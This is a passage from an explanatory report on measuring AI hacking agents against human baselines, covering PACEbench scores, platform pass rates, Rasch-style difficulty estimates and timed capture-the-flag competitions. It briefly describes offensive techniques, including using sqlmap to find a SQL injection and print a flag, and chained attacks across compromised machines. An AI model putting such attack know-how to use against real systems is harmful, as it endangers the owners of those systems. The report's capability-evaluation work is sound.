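| Qwen3-32B | 2 of 17 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 17 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 3 |

These figures appear to come from the conference version by Liu and colleagues. The October 2025 version has no row for GPT-5 and gives GPT-5-mini higher scores on the mixed and chained tasks. Its total for GPT-5-mini doesn't match those scores, while the total in the later version is consistent with the scores given there.

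The results also depend on the agent program and its instructions. When Liu and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in another agent program, CAI, its single-CVE score fell by 0.18, equivalent to solving four tasks instead of seven. GPT-5 sometimes returned an empty plan when words like "attack" appeared often in its instructions. DeepSeek-R1 responded extremely slowly and scored zero, which the researchers treat as an outlier that may reflect a faulty connection or the model's safety training.

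An agent can also make a good deal of progress on a task it fails. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* reports that, on a challenge with a known CVE, agents identified the right CVE in about 57% of runs but failed to build a working attack. A person who got equally far on Chunqiu Yunjing would also count as a failure, or might not count at all.

### Do agents struggle where people struggle?

Liu and colleagues counted how many models solved each CVE and compared that number with the human pass rate. More models solved the CVEs with pass rates above 70%, and the number fell sharply as the pass rate declined. They conclude that the agents' abilities "scale similarly to human expertise".

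They also name two exceptions, CVE-2022-32991 and CVE-2021-41773, which agents solved although people find them difficult. They suggest that a model can quickly try many variations of an attack and can write complicated commands without the typing errors people make. That may be right, but the local copies could also have been easier than the platform's versions.

CVE-2022-32991 is a weak exception. Its pass rate of 50.62% is the fourth-lowest of the 15, but about half the users still passed, if the rate counts users. Users can also automate much of the attack with the free program sqlmap. Once they have registered on the quiz site and copied their login cookie, sqlmap can find the flaw, list the database's tables and print the flag in a few commands. The pass rate may partly measure how many users know about sqlmap.

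CVE-2021-41773 has the lowest user pass rate of all the rated tasks. No model solved more than seven tasks, so any model that solved this one solved at most six others and failed at least eight of the 14 rated tasks that people passed more often. The order of difficulty for at least one agent was therefore quite different from the order for people.

The general pattern is still plausible, but there were only 15 tasks, and most of the successes came from five models. Published attack code could also explain the pattern, with little role for expertise. If the code for a flaw is well known and easy to adapt, more users will find it and more models will have been trained on it, so both success rates would rise.

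### Several services, chained attacks and firewalls

The agent performed worse when the environment contained more than one service. These mixed environments ran up to five services on different ports, and the agent had to work out which ones it could attack. Several models could exploit CVE-2023-50564 when the vulnerable application ran alone, but none succeeded when it ran beside two other applications.

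Liu and colleagues attribute this to harmless machines that distracted the agents. Their appendix doesn't support that explanation for this case, because it lists a known flaw in each of the three applications. Only two of the seven mixed environments include harmless services. The agents may have spent their attempts on the other two flaws, or lost track of what they had tried.

In the chained environments, the agent had to use one compromised machine to reach the next. In one, an SQL injection reveals a password for a second application, where the agent can upload a file that runs commands. From there it can reach a third application on an internal network. Agents got into the first machine but failed to complete the rest. The open models also had trouble because the record of a long attack was longer than they could process.

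The firewall tasks put a web application firewall, a program that blocks suspicious requests, in front of an application with a simple flaw. Liu and colleagues used three real products, and no model got past any of them. They conclude that models don't yet pose a general threat of cyberattack.

That conclusion applies to models from 2025, and mostly to the cheaper ones. PACEbench left out several flagship models because of cost. It also dropped Claude 4, which performed worse than Claude 3.7 in preliminary runs and cost more. Newer models have since completed much longer attacks on AISI's simulated networks, as described earlier, so PACEbench's zeros are weak evidence of what agents can do now. They also don't show that the agents were worse than people at bypassing firewalls, because nobody measured how people did on these tasks.

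### Why 61.8% and 41.2% can't be compared

The average of the 15 user pass rates is 61.8%. The best models solved seven of 17 tasks, or 41.2%. These figures don't establish that the average user of Chunqiu Yunjing was considerably better than the best AI agent. Liu and colleagues don't make this claim, but a reader could easily calculate the two averages and draw that conclusion.

The two averages cover different tasks, because two of the 17 have no human pass rate. A model that solved seven tasks may have solved both of those, one or neither, so it solved between five (33%) and seven (47%) of the other 15.

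The model's figure also depends on the number of attempts. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

If it had this chance on all 17 tasks, it would solve about seven on average. An agent that solved the same seven tasks every time and never solved the other ten would get the same score. Over 85 attempts, the first agent would have eight or nine successes and the second would have 35. To compare single-attempt performance, an evaluator needs the number of successes on each task, which the pass@k formula above also requires. Human users could also try more than once, so giving the agent five attempts isn't necessarily unfair, but nobody knows how many attempts the users made.

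The bigger problem is that a percentage of users and a percentage of targets measure different things. Suppose that 62% of users can solve every target and the other 38% can't solve any. The average pass rate is 62%, and an agent that solves 41% of the targets is better than 38% of users. Now suppose that every user solves 62% of the targets. The average pass rate is the same, but the agent is worse than every user. The published rates are compatible with both cases and many in between, so they can't show where the agent would rank among users.

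### What the platform divides by

Even for one target, the meaning of the pass rate depends on who or what the platform counts. Suppose 200 users open a target, 120 of them submit at least one flag, and 90 eventually submit the correct one. The 120 users submit 180 flags in total, 90 of them correct.

| What the platform divides the 90 successes by | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 200 users who opened the target | 45% |
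| 120 users who submitted at least one flag | 75% |
| 180 submitted flags | 50% |

All three rows describe the same people doing the same work. If one of the unsuccessful users wrote a script that submitted 180 more wrong flags, the last rate would drop to 25%, while the other two would stay the same.

Liu and colleagues call the figure the "human success rate" on the platform but don't give the denominator. iChunqiu doesn't seem to have published a definition either, so an evaluator can't tell whether a rate of 50% means that half the users failed or that many of them mistyped the flag once.

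An agent's score is usually calculated over every task it was given. PACEbench includes even tasks where the model refuses or runs out of memory. The closest equivalent for people is to count every user who opened the target, but this is too strict because some open it only to read the description or see whether it works. Counting only users who submitted a flag ensures that everyone counted made some effort, but it leaves out anyone who worked for hours and found nothing to submit.

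The numerator can also be ambiguous. h0ny's *GreatWall* describes a Chunqiu Yunjing scenario in which the user attacks a fictional company's public website and then takes over its internal network. It has six flags on different machines. If 100 users start, 70 find the first flag and 15 find all six, the pass rate could be 70%, 15%, or the average share of flags found per user, which would be somewhere in between. The evaluator should ask how many users found each flag.

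PentesterLab's *Exercises* shows how many people have solved each exercise and their average time. For example, 91 people had solved one exercise on reviewing a CVE in Python code, in less than an hour on average. These numbers are clearer than an undefined percentage, but they leave out people who tried and failed, as did the solver counts for the Hack The Box machines in the PentestGPT trial.

### How many attempts are behind a rate

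A pass rate based on few users is imprecise even if the denominator is clear. If 30 of 40 users pass, the rate is 75%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 86%. That interval assumes the 40 are a random sample of similar users. With 3,000 passes among 4,000 users, the interval would be about three percentage points wide.

Chunqiu Yunjing publishes its pass rates without counts, but some may rest on only a few dozen users or submissions. Six of the 15 rates match a fraction with a denominator below 60. For example, 32.26% could be 10 of 31, 78.72% could be 37 of 47, and 86.54% could be 45 of 52. If every rate came from thousands of attempts, probably only one or two would match such a simple fraction by chance. Other rates must rest on larger counts, such as 70.57%, which requires at least 187 of 265.

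This is only a hint, because larger counts can produce the same decimals. But if the count behind CVE-2024-23897 is 10 of 31, its interval runs from about 19% to 50%, so that target could be as hard as CVE-2021-41773 or nearly as easy as CVE-2022-32991. An evaluator can ask the platform for the counts instead of guessing.

Having more users reduces only the random error in the pass rate. If the platform counts the wrong thing or a target attracts unusual people, a pass rate based on a million users will be precise but will still measure the wrong quantity.

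### Who chooses to try a target

Users choose which targets to attack, so the people behind one pass rate may be quite different from the people behind another. Suppose 90% of experts and 30% of novices can solve a target. If experts make up 80% of the users who try it, the pass rate is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

If they make up only 20%, the rate is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%

A task's user pass rate depends partly on the mix of experts and novices who attempt it. An agent that solved the task half the time would score below the pass rate if enough of the users were experts, and above it if enough were novices, even though the target and each person's skill were the same. In both cases, the agent would be better than the novices and worse than the experts.

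The mix of users who try a target can change for ordinary reasons. A teacher may assign an easy target to a whole class, which brings in beginners and lowers its pass rate. Beginners may avoid a flaw with an intimidating description, so mostly experts try it and the pass rate makes it look easier than it is. If this happens across the platform, the pass rates of easy and hard targets will be closer together than if the same people tried them all.

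Liu and colleagues refer to the users as human practitioners, but anyone can register on the platform, and the published pass rates don't separate beginners from professional testers. The platform's figures therefore don't support describing the pass rate as an expert baseline.

Agents go through no such selection. PACEbench gave every model all 17 tasks, whether or not they suited it. Letting the agent look at the targets and decide which to attempt might make the comparison with self-selected users fairer, but very few evaluators would be interested in the result.

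### Time, repeat tries and outside help

A user who solves a target after three weeks usually counts the same toward the pass rate as one who solves it in ten minutes. Users can also build on what they learned in earlier sessions, whereas the agent in PACEbench had five separate attempts.

The pass rate also doesn't show how much work a success takes. *CVE-Bench* reports that reproducing the attack on each of its vulnerabilities took people 5 to 24 hours, even though they could follow a published example or the CVE's description. Two targets could both have a 60% pass rate even if one takes minutes and the other a day, so an evaluator who cares about cost or speed also needs to know how long people took.

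Outside help can push the rate up. Some users follow published write-ups, and a few may have had help from an AI model. If 40 of 100 users solve a target unaided and another 30 copy a solution, the platform shows a pass rate of 70%, but the unaided rate is 40%. For an older target, the rate may rise every year as more solutions appear online. The rates that Liu and colleagues recorded in September 2025 are totals up to that date, and targets released in different years may have had different amounts of published help.

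Copied solutions and unlimited time raise the pass rate, while casual visitors who open a target and leave lower it. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct the 61.8% figure.

### Separating a user's skill from a target's difficulty

Psychologists and exam boards have long dealt with a similar problem, because students who take different tests can't be compared by their percentages alone. Their usual solution is an item response model, which estimates the skill of each person and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance that a person with skill *s* solves a task of difficulty *d* is

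P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − d)))

The chance of solving a challenge depends only on the difference between the person's skill and the challenge's difficulty. The chance is 50% if the two are equal, 73% if the person's skill is one unit higher, and 95% if it is three units higher.

Suppose novices with a skill of −1 try target A, which has a difficulty of −1, and experts with a skill of 2 try target B, which has a difficulty of 2. Both targets would have a 50% pass rate. But an expert would solve target A 95% of the time, and a novice would solve target B only 5% of the time. Somebody who saw only the pass rates would think the targets were equally hard.

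A target's pass rate depends on both its difficulty and the skill of the users who tried it, so the rate alone can't separate the two. If the target were one unit harder and every user were one unit more skilled, the rate would be the same. Chunqiu Yunjing provides 15 pass rates, but there are at least 30 unknowns, a difficulty and a user skill level for each target. Users who tried the same target also differ in skill, which adds more unknowns.

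Individual records solve much of the problem, because some people will have tried both targets. Take the users who solved exactly one of the two. Under the model, the number who solved only A divided by the number who solved only B should be about

e^(d_B − d_A)

This formula doesn't depend on the users' skill. If 60 people solved only A and 20 solved only B, the ratio is three, so B is harder by about 1.1 units, whether those 80 people were mostly novices or mostly experts. The method doesn't work if users had more time or help on one target than on the other, because the advantage would make that target look easier than it is.

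Researchers already collect data in this form for AI models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Multi-SWE-bench* has a table that records successes and failures for 82 models on 2,078 programming tasks, but only a third of its cells contain a result. An item response model can work with such gaps if enough models have tried the same tasks to link their results. Likewise, a hacking platform wouldn't need every user to try every target.

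Once the evaluator has estimated the targets' difficulties, they can use an agent's successes and failures to place it on the same scale. The agent would have to attack the platform's own targets or equally hard copies. The evaluator should also score each of the agent's attempts separately, because counting only the best of five would make it look more skilled than it is.

Even then, a single skill score may not describe an agent well. The model assumes that the same targets are easier for everyone, with random exceptions. An agent that solves CVE-2021-41773 but fails eight tasks that people pass more often doesn't fit that assumption well. If this happened repeatedly, the evaluator would need to use separate skill scores for different kinds of task or report the results task by task.

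### Ordering tasks versus claiming human-level skill

Pass rates are still useful for ordering tasks roughly from easy to hard. An evaluator can use them to choose a test set with some tasks that a weak agent can solve and others that will challenge a strong one. Pass rates can also help show whether a new agent makes progress only on targets that most people pass.

For this purpose, the evaluator doesn't need to know exactly what the rate means, as long as the platform calculates it the same way for every target and the crowds are fairly similar. But the crowds may differ, and so may their behaviour. Suppose target A has the 200 openers, 120 submitters and 90 successes from the earlier example, while target B has 100 openers, 90 submitters and 60 successes. If the platform counts openers, B looks easier, at 60% against A's 45%. If it counts submitters, A looks easier, at 75% against B's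 67%.

Grouping tasks broadly by difficulty is safer than ranking them exactly. In PACEbench, six of the rated tasks have pass rates above 70%, six are between 50% and 70%, and three are below 50%. These groups are probably good enough for choosing a mix of tasks. The difference between CVE-2022-32991, at 50.62%, and CVE-2022-22947, at 51.57%, is too small to show which is harder. An evaluator could also have two experienced testers sort the tasks without seeing the pass rates, then recheck any task where their judgment differs sharply from the platform's rate.

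To claim that an agent has reached human-level skill, an evaluator has to specify which humans and compare them with the agent on the same systems, with the same information and similar limits on time and attempts. None of this is available for the pass rates that Liu and colleagues used, so a claim such as "the agent beats the average user" would be unsupported even if the agent solved 80% of the tasks.

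METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives an example of a better-matched comparison from another field. METR asked maintainers of software projects whether they would accept code written by AI models, along with 47 pieces of human-written code that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human code this time, so METR uses 68% as the human baseline. A model whose code they accept 34% of the time reaches half that baseline.

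METR can divide one figure by the other because the maintainers judged both kinds of code. With PACEbench, 41.2% and 61.8% come from different systems, have different denominators and describe different numbers of attempts, so their ratio of 67% doesn't mean that the agent has reached 67% of human performance.

### Data that would make pass rates more useful

The main argument for pass rates is cost. The university study described earlier paid ten professionals $2,000 each to work on one network. A platform's pass rates are free, may include hundreds of people and cover far more targets than a research team could afford to test. The users also chose their own tools and had a real reason to want the flag, which isn't always true of paid volunteers in a short experiment. Pass rates are worth using, and platforms could make them much more informative with data they probably already have.

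| Data to request from the platform | What the evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| The number of users who opened the target, submitted a flag and succeeded | Calculate the rate with a known denominator and a confidence interval |
| The number of flags each user submitted | Separate skilled users from persistent guessers |
| The times of each start, submission and success | Compare people and agents after the same number of minutes or hours |
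| An anonymous code for each user that stays the same across targets | Fit an item response model |
| How many targets each user had solved before | Report novices and experienced users separately |
| The dates of any changes to the target | Avoid combining results from different versions |
| For scenarios with several flags, the number of users who reached each one | Compare partial progress |

Even with anonymous codes, a long record of solves could identify a well-known player. The platform could avoid sharing individual records by running the calculations itself and giving the evaluator only the estimated difficulties. Even the counts in the first row would be much better than a percentage, and they raise few privacy concerns.

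Platform data won't show who followed a solution or got help from a friend, though evaluators could look for clues in solve times. A user who opens a target and submits the flag 40 seconds later has almost certainly solved it before or copied the answer. It would be harder to spot someone who read a solution and then took an hour to carry it out.

If the platform can't provide the data, a small matched trial may be more useful than a pass rate that covers many users but isn't clearly defined. For example, an evaluator could recruit 20 testers, record their experience, and give each of them two hours per target on the containers that the agent will attack. The testers would receive the same description as the agent and follow the same rule on write-ups. Twenty testers would still give a wide confidence interval on each target, but the evaluator would know who they were and could report how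 many of them the agent outperformed.

Evaluators who have only the displayed pass rates can report them as a description of the tasks. For PACEbench, they could accurately report that the best models solved seven of 17 local tasks at least once in five attempts, that Chunqiu Yunjing showed user pass rates of 30% to 87% for 15 of the same CVEs in September 2025, and that the denominator of those rates is unknown.

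## Comparing agents with people in timed competitions

A timed competition avoids some problems with user pass rates, because people and agents get the same new challenges and the same time limit. Organisers also know how many teams registered, how many tried a challenge and how many solved one.

Timed competitions don't control how teams work. A team may be one student or five professionals, and many teams register without trying a challenge. An agent's operator can run dozens of copies in parallel, switch models, spend a lot of money, or nudge the agent when it gets stuck. The claims from the 2025 and 2026 competitions depend heavily on these choices and on which teams the organisers count.

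### Palisade Research's two events in March 2025

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran AI tracks at two Hack The Box competitions. Petrov and Volkov (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that evaluators often underestimate a model because they test it with a weak agent program. For example, GPT-4o originally solved at most 40% of the InterCode challenges but reached 92% after Palisade spent five weeks improving the agent. Palisade therefore offered $7,500 in prizes to attract outside teams with their own agents.

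The first event, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. Competitors could solve all of them on their own computers, which made it easier for AI teams to take part. Palisade set the difficulty so that its own agent, React&Plan, would solve about half.

| Agent | Challenges solved | Final rank |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 | 20 |
| Palisade's version of Claude Code | 19 of 20 | 21 |
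| FCT | 19 of 20 | 30 |
| imperturbable | 19 of 20 | 33 |
| Cyagent | 18 of 20 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 of 20 | 65 |
| React&Plan | 14 of 20 | 66 |

According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, so CAI, which solved 19, came 20th. Speed broke ties, and the best agents were about as fast as the best human teams. Some players on those human teams told Palisade that they had years of competition experience and knew the standard techniques.

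Sources disagree about the number of human teams. Petrov and Volkov report that 403 teams registered and 158 solved at least one challenge, 152 of them human and six AI. Hack The Box and Kearns and colleagues refer to 403 human teams, but that total includes the AI teams. CAI ranked in the top 5% of registered teams but only the top 13% of those that scored.

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) at Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that built CAI, report a field of 163 teams for the same event in *Cybersecurity AI*, but don't define the figure. It is close to 158, so it may count active teams by a slightly different rule. But they also write that CAI's best rank in each of five competitions put it ahead of at least 97.8% of teams. Its best rank in this event was sixth, which would put it ahead of 96.3% of 163 teams or 98.5% of 403, so they seem to have calculated the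 percentage from the 403 registered teams. The 403 and 158 figures are safer to use because their definitions are known.

The second event, Cyber Apocalypse, ran from 21 to 26 March with 62 challenges. Of the 8,129 human teams that registered, 3,994 solved at least one challenge. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine. Palisade hadn't designed its agents for this, and its three entries solved five, three and two challenges. CAI solved 20 and came 859th, just outside the top 10% of registered teams.

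Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that they stopped CAI after three hours, when it was 22nd. Its final rank therefore reflects three hours of work by an agent against several days by human teams. Neither rank shows how CAI would have done if it had run to the end.

### How Palisade turned solve times into task length

Petrov and Volkov also used the Cyber Apocalypse data to estimate how long a task the agents could handle. Hack The Box had recorded when participants first opened each challenge, by downloading its files or starting its target, and when they submitted the flag. Petrov and Volkov used the median time between the two as the challenge's length.

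They then applied METR's 50% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that an agent completes half the time. The method fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where *t* is the time people need, *h* is the horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 15-minute challenge, 50% on a one-hour challenge and 20% on a four-hour one.

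Petrov and Volkov estimated a horizon of about one hour, but it isn't clear which human participants' times this is based on. The text refers to the median participant, while the chart caption refers to the top 1% of human teams. When they recalculated the horizon for different groups of teams, it stayed at a similar order of magnitude, though it could still be several times longer for one group than another.

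The solve times are also rough. A team that downloads all the files at the start and begins one challenge the next day has a very long recorded solve time for it. People who give up have no solve time, so the median for a hard challenge comes mostly from strong players, and a typical participant would have needed longer. CAI's early stop may also have lowered the estimate, if the calculation counted challenges CAI never reached as failures.

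### NeuroGrid and the ratio of 3.2

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition in November 2025 lasted 72 hours and had 36 challenges in nine fields. AI teams and human-only teams competed separately on the same challenges. Hack The Box's report *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, published in March 2026, compares 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human teams that each attempted at least one challenge.

People supervised the agents, so these are results for people working with AI. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes how the fifth-placed AI team worked. 0ca didn't solve any challenge manually but prompted agents to try new approaches when they stopped without a solution. 0ca spread the challenges over six machines and started with a free model, which solved eight. Stronger models solved ten more, and 0ca then worked through others interactively before trying two more agent programs. One of these, OpenAI's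 Codex, solved four more challenges on the last day, including two hard ones, and 0ca regretted not having used the best models sooner. The team's final rank therefore depended partly on 0ca's budget and caution.

Hack The Box reports how many times higher the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was than the human teams':

| Teams compared | AI-assisted rate divided by human rate |
|---|---|
| All that attempted a challenge | 3.2 |
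| Top 25% | 2.84 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 |

The ratio falls as the comparison narrows to stronger teams, probably because many weak or casual human teams solved almost nothing. If the company took the top 5% of each group, the last row compares about six AI-assisted teams with 48 human ones, so one or two teams could noticeably change its ratio.

Hack The Box calculated the ratio of AI-assisted to human solve rates for each challenge and then averaged the 36 ratios, to stop challenges with many participants from dominating the result. With this method, a few successes on a hard challenge can have a large effect on the average. Suppose AI-assisted teams solve an easy challenge 60% of the time and human teams 40%, a ratio of 1.5. On a hard challenge the rates are 5% and 1%, a ratio of 5. The average ratio is 3.25, although the AI-assisted teams' average solve rate (32.5%) is only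 1.6 times the human one (20.5%).

Hack The Box also gives a much smaller difference, 27% against 16%, for teams that completed at least one challenge. There were 87 such AI-assisted teams and 441 human ones. The other teams all scored zero, so it's possible to work out roughly what the average solve rates would be if they counted too:

| Teams counted | AI-assisted | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
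| Solved at least one challenge | 27% of challenges (87 teams) | 16% (441 teams) | 1.7 |
| Attempted at least one | 20% (120 teams) | 7% (958 teams) | 2.7 |
| Registered | 15% (156 teams) | 5% (1,337 teams) | 2.9 |

All three rows cover the same solved challenges. The ratio rises because more than half of the active human teams solved nothing, compared with just over a quarter of the AI-assisted teams. None of the rows reaches 3.2, presumably because the rows use ordinary averages. The company's press release gives the 16% as the rate of "top human-only teams". This contradicts the report, and the figure seems far too low for top teams.

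The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. But there were 958 human teams and only 120 AI-assisted teams, and the best team from the larger group will usually score higher even if the two groups are equally skilled.

The speed results are less clear. Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams in the top 5% worked about four times as fast as human teams, and that the advantage among all teams that solved challenges was 43%. But Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average. Hack The Box doesn't explain when the clock started for each challenge. This matters because an operator can start agents on every challenge at once, while a small human team may not reach some until the second day.

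### Flags, challenges and Alias Robotics' claims

CAI won the AI contest at NeuroGrid with 41 of 45 flags. This is consistent with Hack The Box's figure of 32 of 36 challenges for the best AI-assisted team, because some challenges had more than one flag. For example, 0ca found four of the five flags in one forensics challenge, which added four to 0ca's flag count but didn't complete the challenge.

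CAI missed four flags, and the best AI-assisted team missed four challenges, so the figures are consistent if each missing flag belonged to a different challenge. The success rate is 91% by flags and 89% by challenges. The gap was larger at Cyber Apocalypse, where CAI completed 20 challenges (32% of the total) and captured 30 flags (39%). Evaluators should therefore use the same unit, either flags or challenges, when comparing results.

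Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that competitions made up of separate puzzles are now "a solved game" for well-built agents. They base this on five events in 2025:

| Event | Teams | CAI's best rank during the event | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 403 registered | 6 | 20 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 human teams registered | 22 | 859 |
| Dragos OT CTF | More than 1,200 | 1 | 6 |
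| UWSP Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14 | 21 |
| NeuroGrid, AI teams only | 155 | 1 | 1 |

The team running CAI emphasises its best ranks because they deliberately paused it in several events. However, early ranks favour a fast agent, which solves the easier challenges before most people get to them. Claude's rank also fell, without any planned pause, in a competition for technology companies that Anthropic entered it in in June 2025. Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th of about 180 teams.

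At the 48-hour Dragos industrial control systems event, the team paused CAI after 24 hours. CAI had earned its last points at 20.3 hours, after running out of high-confidence challenges, so it might not have scored much more if it had continued.

The paper also claims that CAI reached 10,000 points at Dragos 37% faster than the top five human teams. That figure compares CAI's 1,846 points per hour with the human teams' average of 1,347, which includes one team that started slowly and averaged 491. Without that team, CAI's advantage falls to 18%. The fastest human team reached 10,000 points only about ten minutes after CAI.

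A larger claim, that CAI was 20 times as fast as human teams at NeuroGrid, appears to be a mistake. CAI reached 10,517 points in 64 minutes, and according to the paper's discussion, human teams needed more than 24 hours. But in the detailed results, the competitor that took more than 24 hours is 0ca, the AI team that had started with a free model. The comparison therefore shows only that CAI was much faster than another AI team.

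Results from harder competitions also show that agents had not mastered this type of event by 2025. Claude failed every challenge it tried in that year's DEF CON qualifier. Include Security reports that players at the DEF CON final in August solved two challenges with major help from language models but found the models of little use on the rest. By December, agents working on their own could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, another difficult competition.

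SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) reports a similar claim from another company, Tenzai, that its agent outperformed more than 99% of human participants in a set of competitions. Readers can't tell what that percentage means without knowing how many of those participants were active, how long the agent ran and how much help it had.

### Twelve agent configurations on fresh challenges

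Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, had more control over the agents. They organised a 24-hour university competition with 95 participants and 17 new challenges, worth 7,700 points in total. In parallel, they ran four agent programs, each with three Claude models, on the same challenges, for a total of 12 configurations.

Each configuration had up to three attempts per challenge, with a higher spending limit each time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the limits were $3, $5 and $10. The results varied widely even with this one model:

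| Agent program, with Sonnet 4.5 | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| A company's proprietary agent | 12 of 17 |
| Claude Code | 11 of 17 |
| NYU agent | 7 of 17 |
| Cybench agent | 3 of 17 |

The two weaker programs gave the model a limited set of special tools, while the stronger ones let it run ordinary commands and install what it needed. The choice of model also affected performance, with the proprietary agent scoring 4,900 points with Sonnet 4.5 but only 1,100 with the older Haiku 3.5.

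The score of 4,900 would have placed second among the top ten human teams. The cost is $96.32 in the introduction but $95.32 in the results section. The average costs for each type of challenge add up to about $95, which supports the lower figure. Tang and colleagues write that the agent needed only about four hours, but the average times add up to nearly 15. The four-hour figure may leave out time spent on failures after the last success.

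The second-place finish was probably among a few dozen teams, since 51.16% of human teams solved one challenge and 44.19% solved another, which would be 22 and 19 of 43 teams. The result is also the best of 12 configurations, and one picked in advance might have done considerably worse.

The human teams also used AI. Tang and colleagues gave 41 participants an assistant called CTFriend, with access to the same family of Claude models, and recorded how they used it. Many teams gave it whole challenges to solve. Inexperienced participants often repeated the same request in the hope of a better answer, which rarely worked. The study therefore compares autonomous agents with people, many of whom had AI help and some of whom used it poorly.

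With a small amount of expert help, the proprietary agent would have ranked first. Its developers went back to the five challenges it had failed and guided it when it got stuck. On one, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a graphical program on a computer without a display. A person told it to examine the code instead and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. The agent solved two of the five with this help, which raised its score to 5,700. That isn't a fair competition score, because the developers had extra time and already knew which challenges the agent had failed.

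### First-solve time and the fastest expert

Some evaluators use the time until the first team solves a challenge instead of a team's rank. This first-solve time is easy to collect, because many competitions publish it, and it measures difficulty in minutes or hours. Cybench (2024) used it for its 40 challenges. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) recounts that the strong models of the time could solve challenges that took people up to 11 minutes.

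The 11-minute figure measures how hard the challenges were for the fastest human team, not how long the models took. It is also out of date. According to 0ca, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 20% of Cybench, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 86% ten months later.

First-solve time depends on the fastest competitor, so it can be much shorter than a typical expert's time. It also falls as more people take part. Suppose 1% of teams can solve a challenge within ten minutes. With 50 teams, the chance that at least one does is 39%. With 500 teams, it is 99%, although the teams are no more skilled on average. The clock starts when organisers release the challenge, so an easy challenge that everyone ignores for three hours has a first-solve time of more than three hours.

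*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) shows how the bias affects a time horizon. The study tested models on 50 problems from a mathematics website and used the fastest human solvers as its baseline. When the baseline included only the fastest person on each problem, GPT-5.4 had a 50% horizon of 2.68 hours. Typical solvers would take longer, so using their times would give the model a longer horizon. According to the study, some of the fastest people may also have used AI, especially on the newest problems.

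### When the people in the baseline use AI

This problem is hard to avoid in recent competitions. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* covers three years of the company's annual competition for corporate security teams. In 2026, 54 teams registered 93 accounts for AI agents. These accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Agents were much more common among the best teams, and 17 of the top 25 had at least one.

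A human baseline drawn from the top 25 would therefore consist mostly of teams that already had agents. Leaving out those 17 teams might not fix this, because the figures count only accounts that teams had designated for agents. A player who copied a challenge into a chatbot and submitted the answer from a personal account would still appear unassisted.

Solve times changed considerably over the three years:

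| Year | Median time from the start of the event to a solve | Teams that completed every challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26.1 hours | 2 |
| 2025 | 16.3 hours | 3 |
| 2026 | 13.8 hours | 15 |

Hack The Box calls AI "a leading accelerator" but acknowledges that the data can't isolate a single cause. The challenges, competitors, preparation and tools all changed. About four-fifths of the drop in the median came between 2024 and 2025, whereas the number of complete solutions rose mainly in 2026. Strong teams may also be more likely to build agents, which could explain the link between agents and high ranks.

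Security Boulevard covers a longer period, using first-solve times from published write-ups for 423 Hack The Box machines released between March 2017 and October 2025. The time until someone first gained administrator rights fell by 16.5% a year, and the time until someone first gained ordinary user access fell by 16.0%. A trend this strong is very unlikely to be due to chance. But release date explains only about 12% of the variation in the time to administrator rights, so it is a poor guide to how quickly someone will solve a particular machine.

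The article then compares machines released before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022:

| Difficulty | Median time to administrator rights before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 54.8 minutes | 28.9 minutes | −47% |
| Medium | 106.0 minutes | 72.5 minutes | −32% |
| Hard | 261.1 minutes | 191.1 minutes | −27% |
| Insane | 926.6 minutes | 302.5 minutes | −67% |

A steady decline that began in 2017 would also produce lower medians in the later period. The midpoints of the two periods are about 4.3 years apart, and a constant fall of 16.5% a year would reduce solve times by 54% over that interval:

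1 − 0.835^4.3 = 0.54

Three of the four groups fell by less than this, so the medians are compatible with a trend that started well before ChatGPT and didn't speed up afterwards. The larger drop for insane machines might reflect AI use, but it rests on only 15 machines from the later period.

The article considers other explanations, such as more players, more write-ups to learn from and better conventional tools. It rejects player growth as a full explanation because more players should speed up solves at all difficulty levels about equally, and it claims that the drop in solve times increases with difficulty. In the table, however, easy machines sped up more than medium and hard ones. AI may well have contributed, but the first-solve records can't establish how much because they don't show which players used it.

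### Labelling a baseline by date and AI use

The article proposes a "Solved with AI" option that players would tick when they submit a flag. Some would forget or lie, but even rough data would be more useful than none. Until platforms collect it, evaluators should state when people attempted the challenges and what is known about their use of AI:

| Human baseline | Date | AI use by the people |
|---|---|---|
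| Early Hack The Box first solves | March 2017 to November 2022 | Before ChatGPT |
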